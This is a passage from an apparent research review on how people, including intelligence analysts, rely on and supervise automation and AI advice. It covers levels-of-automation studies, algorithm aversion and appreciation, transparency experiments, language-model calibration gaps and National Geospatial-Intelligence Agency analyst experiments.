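Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went through the other four and found no consistent pattern:

- Military personnel doing an unmanned aircraft task outside their expertise did worse on routine work with more automation.
- Active-duty military personnel scheduling several unmanned aircraft showed no effect on routine performance or awareness.
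- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure.
- Airline pilots did better on routine work with more automation.

Of the four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. Together they therefore give little support to the lumberjack effect among professionals, but they are not strong evidence against it either.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used paper-free procedure software in a manual version and three more automated ones. With more automation, their situation awareness rose, while their workload and their performance when something failed didn't change.

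Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed, while the procedure software kept working. This is a strong objection, because the lumberjack effect concerns what people do when their support fails. A machine that helps with faults and keeps working could easily make people better at handling them.

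They also questioned the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight because performance didn't change.

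Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect extends to complex workplaces. An intelligence agency can therefore reasonably worry about the effect and plan for it, but it hasn't been established in trained staff.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly that degrees of automation describe real work poorly. Their 2018 paper cites a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that began with strict, numbered levels of automation. Several of them gave up the levels because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately. An analyst might similarly use machine translation all day, turn off automatic linking for one difficult country and ask for a draft only when she is late. Describing her as working at "level three" would leave out which functions she uses and when.

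### Is a person with a machine better than either alone?

The experiments on degrees of automation mostly test how people cope when a machine fails. Newer research tests whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws on 74 papers, found in a search of 5,126, that reported results for the person alone, the system alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons. Participants included doctors, students and crowd workers.

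The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
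| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better of the two, on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better of the two, on tasks that create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The average result resembles that of Analyst B in the earlier example, who did better with the machine than alone but worse than the machine by itself. But individual results varied enormously, so the average is a poor predictor for any one system.

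Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

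A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95 per cent of the bird pictures and 88 per cent of the reviews. The bird-watchers came within five points of the limit for their task. The people judging reviews fell 19 points short of theirs, so they often picked the wrong answer when the right one was available.

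Results were better for creative tasks than for decisions. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks alone was not. Vaccaro and colleagues think the difference arose because creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

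Comparing a person and AI working together with the better of the two working alone matters most when an organisation is free to drop the other. An intelligence agency usually can't drop the analyst, who has to answer for the assessment, so it may care more that people did better with AI than alone. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person can't do alone, such as comparing 100,000 pairs of reports in an afternoon, and machines may help analysts most with these.

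### What happens when people can learn from the results

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 had conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case.

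Combinations did somewhat better with feedback, with an average g of +0.12 against the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The researchers think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations go with wrong answers.

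None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from something else about the studies. Berger and colleagues checked several other study characteristics, and the direction of the result held. If they are right, the original meta-analysis's findings are too pessimistic for people who get regular feedback, but not for intelligence analysts, who rarely find out whether a link was real.

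### Supervising an agent that does the whole job

Newer AI agents plan a task, carry out many steps and return finished work, which puts them near the top of all four stages. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much users took part in each phase, so they were in effect comparing degrees of automation.

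Users who were involved could repair flawed plans and correct errors as the agent worked, which improved the results. But some users made good plans worse. Being involved also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. These findings fit earlier evidence that automation reduces workload, and the recommendation to keep people involved where errors matter.

However, involvement didn't make people's trust match the agent's results. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled users into trusting the agent when it was wrong. This casts some doubt on the idea that taking part in choices is enough to keep people aware, although trust and awareness are different things. A person who edits a plan the agent wrote may not think as hard as someone who writes their own.

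In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how people miss an agent's errors. In their experiment, 36 people with varying programming experience worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made its checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded what people did on screen, where they looked, their heart activity and how confident they felt.

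People readily noticed the defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, or never ran a test that could have exposed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. One reported not looking at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A third said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". In an activity log, someone replying this way would still appear to be supervising the agent closely.

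The agent did most of the work in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more defects with less automation. It does show a kind of failure that the older research largely didn't study. When Onnasch and colleagues measured performance after a breakdown, the automation had stopped and people knew they had to take over. But when an agent's work has a silent defect, it looks complete, and nobody knows they need to take over. The evidence so far makes the older pattern plausible for agents, but these experiments haven't tested its central claim that more automation makes failures harder to recover from.

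### How similar these tasks are to analysis

Pilots and analysts both combine information from several sources under time pressure, and both can come to depend on a machine that is usually right. But an aircraft's state changes by the second, so a pilot who loses track of it may have no time to catch up, while an analyst can normally go back to a source such as a customs record. An analyst who is out of the loop doesn't know how strong the evidence is or which reports the machine discarded, and she may not realize this until an official asks a question she can't answer.

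Nuclear operators are closer to analysts in training and experience than students are. But operators follow written procedures and can check instruments, while analysts often have to decide what would count as evidence. Analysts' sources may also be trying to deceive them.

The classification experiments are quite similar to one part of an analyst's work, deciding whether two reports concern the same man. She chooses between fixed options with a machine's advice. She may well be worse at this than the machine across thousands of routine names, but better when the answer depends on knowing how a particular family spells its name. Based on the meta-analysis, we would expect combining their judgments to help where she is better and hurt where the machine is better. An agency would therefore want to know which situation it faces before deciding how much to automate, and it could find out for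 old cases with known answers.

Drafting an assessment looks more like the creative tasks, but a higher score for writing matters little if a well-written paragraph rests on a false link. Supervising a coding agent is probably the closest match, because in both cases a person receives a finished product that she could have made herself and has to decide how much of it to check. Programmers can at least run the code. The analyst's equivalent of a silent defect is a paragraph that has correct citations and sensible caveats but identifies the wrong man, and she has no test to run on it before the deadline.

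Most of these experiments also ended within a session, so they couldn't show what years of delegation do to a person's skill. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that AI had made work faster but that "my coding skills are getting rusty". When a drafting agent fails, an experienced analyst who can draw on years of her own comparisons might react quite differently from a new recruit who has used the agent since her first day.

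## How people respond as the machine seems more sophisticated

People may respond differently to a machine that seems cleverer, more complex or more human, even when its work stays the same. Researchers have studied this mostly with students, online workers and other lay people. Some participants dropped a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while others followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. The experiments put people in different situations, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

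### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, visitors to a university laboratory used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well past business students had done. In the other two, online workers ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

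In four of the studies, one group of participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, another saw a person's forecasts, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The person was usually the participant. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

The model was the better choice in every condition. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about business students, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often, although in one study the difference was not statistically significant.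 Seeing a person make larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce the tendency to choose the person.

Participants' confidence followed a similar pattern. These are the averages from the first study, on a five-point scale:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
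| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could get only 6 right. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16, which was closer to the truth. They expected to get only about 9 right themselves, so on average they still thought the model was better. Even so, seeing the model's errors led them to make worse choices.

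The word "aversion" can make the effect sound larger than it was. Among people in that study who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, most bet on it whether or not they had seen it perform (55 per cent of those who had and 63 per cent of those who hadn't).

Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a person's error but see the model's as permanent. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only to explore possible explanations, so the ratings don't establish that the belief caused the effect.

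The bonus rule may also have contributed, because participants had to commit to one source. In the business-student studies, that choice applied to all ten bonus forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) concluded from three later studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An analyst usually has this freedom, since she can use one of the machine's links, reword another and leave out a third.

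### Before people see any mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Their participants gave estimates before and after receiving advice. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. The table gives the average weight of advice, or how far people moved their estimates towards the advice.

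| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Advice "from other people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Songs' positions in the next chart | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| How attracted one person would be to another | 286 | 26% | 38% |

The third result is the most surprising, because people seem better suited than machines to judge attraction. The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the result. On average, the academics expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

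Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the earlier studies. They asked 403 people to choose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus, without showing them the past performance of either. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. A separate test with national-security professionals produced a different pattern.

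People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still underuse it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that had averaged 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the one person's and all the way to the average. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's estimate and 34 per cent towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the most accurate weighting.

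### Why the results differ

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues, lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw of the algorithm's accuracy | Some groups saw its forecasts beside the true results | Nothing |
| What they compared it with | Usually their own forecasts | Usually advice from other people |
| How they responded | Chose one source to determine the bonus | Usually moved their own estimate as far as they liked |

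Whether people had seen the algorithm's mistakes probably explains most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion studies preferred the model or were indifferent if they hadn't seen it perform. Both sets of experiments are consistent with people starting with high expectations of an algorithm and losing confidence when it falls short.

People's attachment to their own judgement explains some of the remaining resistance. The drop from 88 to 66 per cent in the airline task came from replacing a stranger's estimate with the participant's own. Someone who rejects the machine may therefore have no particular objection to machines. An analyst who has spent a week deciding that the importer is harmless might resist a warning from a colleague as strongly as one from the matcher.

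How people learn about a machine's performance may matter too. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed data from medical research that had concluded that people always prefer a human provider. It found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. A summary of a machine's record may persuade people more than watching it beat a person while making visible mistakes. But forecasting and medical care differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

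How people respond to AI advice also varies with how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults from nine countries a national-security task that involved identifying aircraft. Some received advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which is overreliance on a machine's output, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

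This result suggests that aversion and overreliance can appear in the same experiment, among different people. Participants' responses also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. That last result is evidence that an adviser's description can influence people independently of what the adviser does.

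The researchers couldn't assign people a level of AI knowledge. People who know more about AI may also differ in age, education or interest in technology, so teaching analysts about AI wouldn't necessarily change how they respond. The task was closer to intelligence work than guessing a stranger's weight is, but the participants were members of the public, and the questions had known answers.

### When an algorithm looks too simple

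Most people say they want to know how an algorithm works. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, surveyed 450 undergraduates in an operations management class, and 94.9 per cent wanted information about the procedure behind any advice they received. The students then did a task in which they chose spare parts to stock within a weight limit. They all received the same optimal advice, but those who also received an explanation of the fairly simple procedure behind it followed the advice less often.

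To test whether simplicity was the problem, the researchers ran a larger experiment with 509 online workers. Each worker saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products, forecast the next period, received advice and could then revise the forecast. Everyone received the same advice. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced it. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the ten past figures, and a third learned that the algorithm was a neural network and saw how it calculated its forecasts.

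| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight of advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of the final forecast, in units | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

The average was the best available method for these sales figures, so the neural network's complexity added nothing. People still gave the advice less weight when they knew it was an average, and their final forecasts had errors 21 per cent larger than those of the group given no explanation. The algorithm's average error was only 66.2 units, so all three groups would have done better by always accepting its advice.

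People used the average least, although they understood it best. How much they used the advice depended on whether they thought the method was complex enough for the task. Among people who thought it was too simple, the weight they gave the advice was about 15 percentage points lower for each further step towards "too simple" on a seven-point scale. Among those who thought it was too complex, the weight barely changed. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) describe this pattern as a plateau in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the published version of the research, and support it with a second experiment.

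These results don't show that agencies should hide simple methods. The advice in the sales experiment was always good, so using it less was always a mistake. But an analyst who learns how the document matcher works might reject its links to transliterated names, which would be an improvement, or its links to all names, which would not. Weight of advice would fall in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the analyst's decisions improved.

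The workers in the sales experiment were also a selected group. Of the 1,322 people who agreed to take part, the researchers turned away 626 for failing comprehension questions on the first attempt. Those who remained were probably better than average at following an explanation of a neural network, or at least more patient in reading one.

### Machines that look or sound like people

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, studied what happens when a humanlike adviser starts making mistakes. Across three experiments, they compared advisers presented as a computer, an avatar (an animated humanlike character) and a person. People's trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way.

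A later experiment, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate this effect with 60 people who were guessing the meanings of 96 foreign words. They received recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each adviser's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, 50 and finally zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

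The replication doesn't refute the original result. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six words for each combination of adviser and reliability, which isn't much to base a trust rating on. Participants also met all four advisers, and comparing them may have drawn attention to their accuracy. But the replication makes it risky for a designer to assume that a face will preserve people's trust.

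It is also unclear why a designer would want a human-like appearance to help an adviser keep people's trust. Once an adviser is always wrong, people should reject everything it recommends. If they still trust it because it looks human, they are likely to overrely on it. Lasting trust is useful only if the adviser is still worth following after its mistakes.

Appearance may affect how people feel about a machine without changing what they believe. In two experiments from *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and were then given a witness statement containing false details, supposedly written by a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the false details misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much participants trusted the robot. An analyst who finds a chatbot creepy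 may therefore still absorb a false detail from its summary.

When asked, people don't seem to place much value on humanlike qualities in machines. In a survey described in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* (Blaha and Morris, 2023), over 1,100 users of smart devices rated 116 possible characteristics of a good machine teammate on a seven-point scale. They rated being reliable, competent and communicative highest, with a median of 5.90, and building a humanlike relationship lowest, at 4.47. Webb similarly concludes in *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on videos, that an agent's performance may influence trust more than humanlike looks or behaviour do.

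Survey answers are weak evidence of how people will behave. The students who said they wanted explanations, for example, then used the advice less. The people who most valued humanlike relationships were more inclined to regard their devices as teammates, so an average rating may hide a group that responds strongly to the devices.

Describing a machine as a partner may have more effect than giving it a face. Blaha and Morris cite a 1995 experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon in which some participants believed their results depended partly on a computer's. Those participants conformed more to the computer, rated its information more highly and said they were more open to its influence. This is a reason for caution about the CIA's plan for "AI co-workers", because the name could encourage analysts to agree with the software before they have any evidence that it is right.

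### Language models and overestimated knowledge

In most of these experiments, the machine's advice was a number or a short recommendation. A language model also writes prose around its answer, and readers can mistake good writing for knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking participants to read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be correct.

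The researchers compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from the model itself, and looked for two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the reader and the model's internal confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

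Suppose a model's internal confidence that the importer and the engineer are the same man is 60 per cent. It writes a fluent paragraph about the surname and the freight company, and after reading it the analyst is 85 per cent sure. The calibration gap for that answer is 25 percentage points. If she is 85 per cent sure after every such paragraph, she also can't tell which answers to check, though the model's internal confidence might have helped her decide.

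Readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, so at least part of the problem was how the models expressed themselves.

People in the sales experiment gave less weight to a good forecast when they learned that it was a simple average, and readers here gave more credit to an answer when its explanation was longer. In both cases, people seem to have treated elaborateness as a sign of quality. Extra detail can justify confidence if an analyst checks it, for example by opening the documents cited in a long answer, rather than just noticing that the answer is long.

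Some language models also display reasoning before they answer, which makes the output longer and more elaborate. These findings suggest that visible reasoning would raise readers' confidence whether or not the answer was right. It could also lower their confidence if they spot a bad step, as happened when people saw an algorithm make forecasting errors. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to keep the answer the same and compare the reasoning with other text of the same length, rather than with the answer alone.

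Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one raises a similar problem, because the stronger model may write more fluently and at greater length as well as more accurately. Researchers could give people identical answers and attribute them to an older or a newer model, which would show the effect of reputation alone. They could also show the two models' real answers without naming the models, and measure how well readers separate right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments described here used either method.

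A more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to predict. Blaha and Morris mention a 2019 experiment in which people spent a session with a high-performing image classifier, then predicted its behaviour correctly only 73 per cent of the time. An agency that replaces a weak model with a strong one might get better answers while its analysts become worse at knowing which answers to doubt.

### How dated the machines are

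The machines in most of these experiments were primitive by the standards of late 2026. Dietvorst used a statistical formula with a handful of inputs, and Logg used an average. The "complex" algorithm in the sales experiment was a neural network that forecast one number from ten others, with calculations short enough to show to participants. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues studied, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were more capable but are now several generations old. No participant in these experiments supervised an agent that searched thousands of files, planned its own work and returned a finished assessment.

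The model that forecast business students' results was more accurate than the participants but still not very good, which most weakens the prediction that people will abandon a machine after seeing it err. In the first study, relying on the model would have earned people an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came within five percentiles of the right answer less than a fifth of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expected people to keep using an algorithm if its advantage were large enough or its errors rare enough.

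Rare errors are also harder to learn from. Suppose an analyst finds out the truth about one link in every 20. If the matcher is wrong about one link in five, she will discover an error about once every 100 links. If it is wrong about one in 100, she will discover one about every 2,000 links, and could work for months without a reason to doubt it. Aversion may then be a smaller problem than overreliance, although one conspicuous error after months of good results could still come as a shock. We can't tell from the experiments how she would react, because they showed people 10 or 15 forecasts in one sitting.

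The findings about labels have probably aged too. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define an algorithm, 42 per cent gave answers involving mathematics, equations or calculations, the most common kind of response. Someone who hears the word today may think of a chatbot or a social media feed. People may also expect methods to be more complex than they once did, which would make more of an agency's older tools seem too simple to its analysts. A user who has watched a chatbot correct itself after a complaint may no longer believe that machines can't learn from mistakes, even if the correction lasts only for that conversation.

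Humanlike presentation has changed even more. In 2016, researchers needed an avatar to make a computer seem like a person, while current language models write fluently in the first person by default. A new experiment would have to test the effects of removing humanlike qualities as well as adding them.

The gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured is specific to the models they tested. If a newer model is right more often, the same confidence in its answers could be justified. The tendency to find longer answers more convincing comes from readers, so it may persist as models change. But regular users may have learned to discount long answers, and analysts, who are trained to question sources, may respond differently from the lay readers in these experiments.

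## What working analysts did in experiments and field studies

Researchers have tested AI support on working analysts less often than on students and online workers, and usually in small studies. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes some of the most detailed experiments. Hood works for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, and did the research as a fellow of the National Intelligence University. He tested whether professionals do better when a machine shows more of its working, and whether letting them choose how much they see helps.

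### Counting cars

Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence and asked them to count the four-door sedans in four satellite images. The 47 who finished had an average of eight years' experience. The images were blurry and also contained two-door sedans and hatchbacks. Two imagery analysts had counted the cars beforehand to establish the right answers. They agreed about 92 per cent of the time and discussed the rest.

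An AI agent offered its own count for each image, supposedly after running six models. Hood randomly assigned the participants to one of two formats:

- In the "low explainability" format, the agent picked the best model and displayed its count as a single number.
- In the "high explainability" format, the agent displayed a table of all six models, with figures for features such as shadow and angle. The analyst had to find the model with the lowest values on two standard measures of fit, then read off its count.

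In Hood's sample image, the six models counted 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 sedans, and the best-fitting model's answer was 4.

| | Single number | Table of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the analyst's count | 6.06 | 3.94 |
| Average distance from the agent's count | 6.01 | 5.01 |
| Stated reliance on the agent, out of 7 | 3.72 | 3.35 |

Analysts with the table made errors about 35 per cent smaller, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The difference in stated reliance narrowly missed significance, and the difference in distance from the agent's count was not close to significant. Hood reports the effect on accuracy as 3.35 standard deviations, which would be enormous, but he seems to have divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation. His test result implies an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still fairly large.

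Hood simulated the agent by drawing its counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, and the table of models was artificial too. The explanation therefore had no faithfulness, and understanding the machine can't be why the analysts did better. Even a real table of this kind wouldn't have shown an analyst which cars the agent had missed.

Hood suspects that the detailed format made people think harder about the task. They may also have seen from the six conflicting counts that the agent was unsure, and gone back to the image. Or the benefit may have come from the lower degree of automation, which Hood changed at the same time as he added information. The agent chose between the models when it gave a single number, while analysts with the table had to choose for themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

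Dropouts cast some doubt on the result. Of the 37 analysts assigned to the single number, 25 finished, compared with 22 of the 38 assigned to the table. The difference in completion rates wasn't significant, but if the table drove away the less patient analysts, those who stayed would have counted more carefully whichever format they were given.

### Letting professionals choose

In Hood's other experiment with professionals, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA counted the spelling and grammar mistakes in text passages, again with an agent's help. This time everyone learned about both formats. Half chose which one to use, and Hood randomly assigned the others to a format.

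About two-thirds of those with a choice picked the single number. These are the average errors in participants' counts:

| | Single number | Table of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Format assigned by Hood | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| Format chosen by the participant | 3.35 | 3.46 |

Among participants with no choice of format, those with the table did much better, as in the car experiment. Among those who chose, accuracy was almost the same with either format. People with the single number did better if they had chosen it, but people with the table did slightly worse if they had chosen it, and the overall effect of choice on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.15). Hood's conclusion that professionals are more accurate when they can choose how much explanation they get, whichever level they choose, is therefore broader than his figures support.

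Choice had a much larger effect on whether people finished. Of the 62 people who could choose, 55 completed the task (89 per cent), compared with 28 of the 62 who couldn't (45 per cent). In his monograph, Hood treats completion as a measure of engagement.

But the people without a choice knew that another format existed and that they couldn't have it, and some may have left because they resented this. In the car experiment, where analysts had no choice and each knew about only one format, 63 per cent finished. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants were different, but it suggests that refusing people a choice may discourage them as much as offering one encourages them.

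The dropouts also make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Only 14 people finished in each of the groups without a choice, and they may have been unusually diligent or simply less busy. In the groups with a choice, the people who picked the table may have differed from those who picked the single number in ways that affected their accuracy. Hood's statistics imply that he analysed about 72 people, although 83 finished.

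For an agency, the finding on completion may still matter more than the one on accuracy, because analysts usually have to finish an assessment but can stop using a tool. A simple setting might keep them using it and would take little effort to provide. Hood warns against offering too many settings, because other research has found that too many options can make decisions worse.

### What professionals said and what they did

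The proofreading experiment is also unusually direct evidence that professionals' stated reliance can differ from their behaviour. People who could choose a format rated their reliance on the agent at 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for people who couldn't, a highly significant difference. But their answers were hardly any closer to the agent's, differing from them by an average of about 3.5 mistakes with a choice and 3.7 without, a gap that was far from significant.

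Hood suggests that timing may explain the mismatch. He measured behaviour during the task but asked about reliance afterwards, when people may have reported a general impression. Someone who was glad to have a choice might well remember the agent as more helpful than it was.

His behavioural measure is also imperfect. He didn't record what people would have answered without the agent, so someone who ignored it and counted well could look much like someone who copied a good count. The experiments on switching after advice avoid this problem by recording people's answers before giving them advice.

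It is also unclear which format made people say they relied on the agent more. For the proofreading experiment, Hood gives average ratings of 3.90 for the single number and 3.30 for the table, but his breakdown of the same ratings by group produces the same averages with the labels reversed. His results section for the car experiment says that the more explainable format reduced analysts' dislike of the agent, but his discussion says the format increased it. In either case, analysts who disliked the agent more said they relied on it less.

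This uncertainty affects Hood's conclusion that self-assessed experts engage only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. He argues that professionals were more accurate with the detailed output but preferred the simple one, because explanations of complicated methods are usually complicated. He worries that the gain in accuracy may not last if analysts come to avoid a tool they dislike. The conflicting results on dislike give this worry little support, but it is consistent with most people choosing the single number.

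However, Hood told both groups that the agent used the same six models. The experiments therefore show that many professionals would rather not read a table of regression results, but not how they react to a cleverer machine. The sales experiment in the last section varied the method behind the advice, and people gave less weight to the advice when they thought the method was too simple. An analyst could easily want both a sophisticated method and a short answer.

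The experiments with professionals also included no novices, so they can't show that expertise caused the reluctance. Elsewhere in the monograph, Hood compared "experts" with "nonexperts" among 260 Mechanical Turk workers judging invented film posters. He made some of them feel expert by giving them tips that matched a quiz. The self-described nonexperts accepted more of the agent's recommendations when its wording changed between practice and the real task, for example from "likely" to "75-percent probability", while the experts were largely unaffected. Applying this result to analysts would be risky because their expertise comes from years of work.

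### Forecasters who discounted advice

The experiments by Logg and colleagues described earlier included a test with national-security professionals who make forecasts for work. The professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from other people.

That last detail makes a specific dislike of machines an unlikely explanation. The professionals seem to have trusted their own forecasts more than anyone else's. Similarly, lay people in the airline task were less willing to choose an algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate.

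Ignoring advice hurt the professionals because the advice was good, but it would have protected them from a machine that was often wrong. They probably had a low RAIR, meaning they often failed to switch when the advice was better. The experiment can't show whether they were good at recognising bad advice or would have resisted all advice equally.

### Knowing what the machine searched for

A machine can also supply the evidence an analyst bases her judgement on, and she may then have no forecast of her own to defend. Researchers studied this with Pan, an experimental system that answers questions in ordinary language about a criminal investigation.

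Pan's designers interviewed four experienced analysts about memorable investigations and identified 658 specific questions that the analysts had needed to answer. They then built computer processes to answer those kinds of questions. *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong. An analyst asks whether two people are linked, and the system replies "No link found." The system may have looked only for direct links, while the analyst assumes it also looked for links through other people.

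In the uranium case, the importer might know the engineer through a cousin and a shipping agent. If the machine searched only for direct links, "No link found" would be correct, but the analyst could wrongly conclude that the two men are unconnected. She needs to know where the search stopped, and explaining the output wouldn't help much because the machine found no link to explain.

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested whether this kind of information helps. They recruited ten operational analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, each with at least three years' full-time experience in a role involving network analysis. All ten could see a diagram of the people, phones and companies that Pan had retrieved. Five could also read descriptions of the goals and limits of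 each of Pan's processes.

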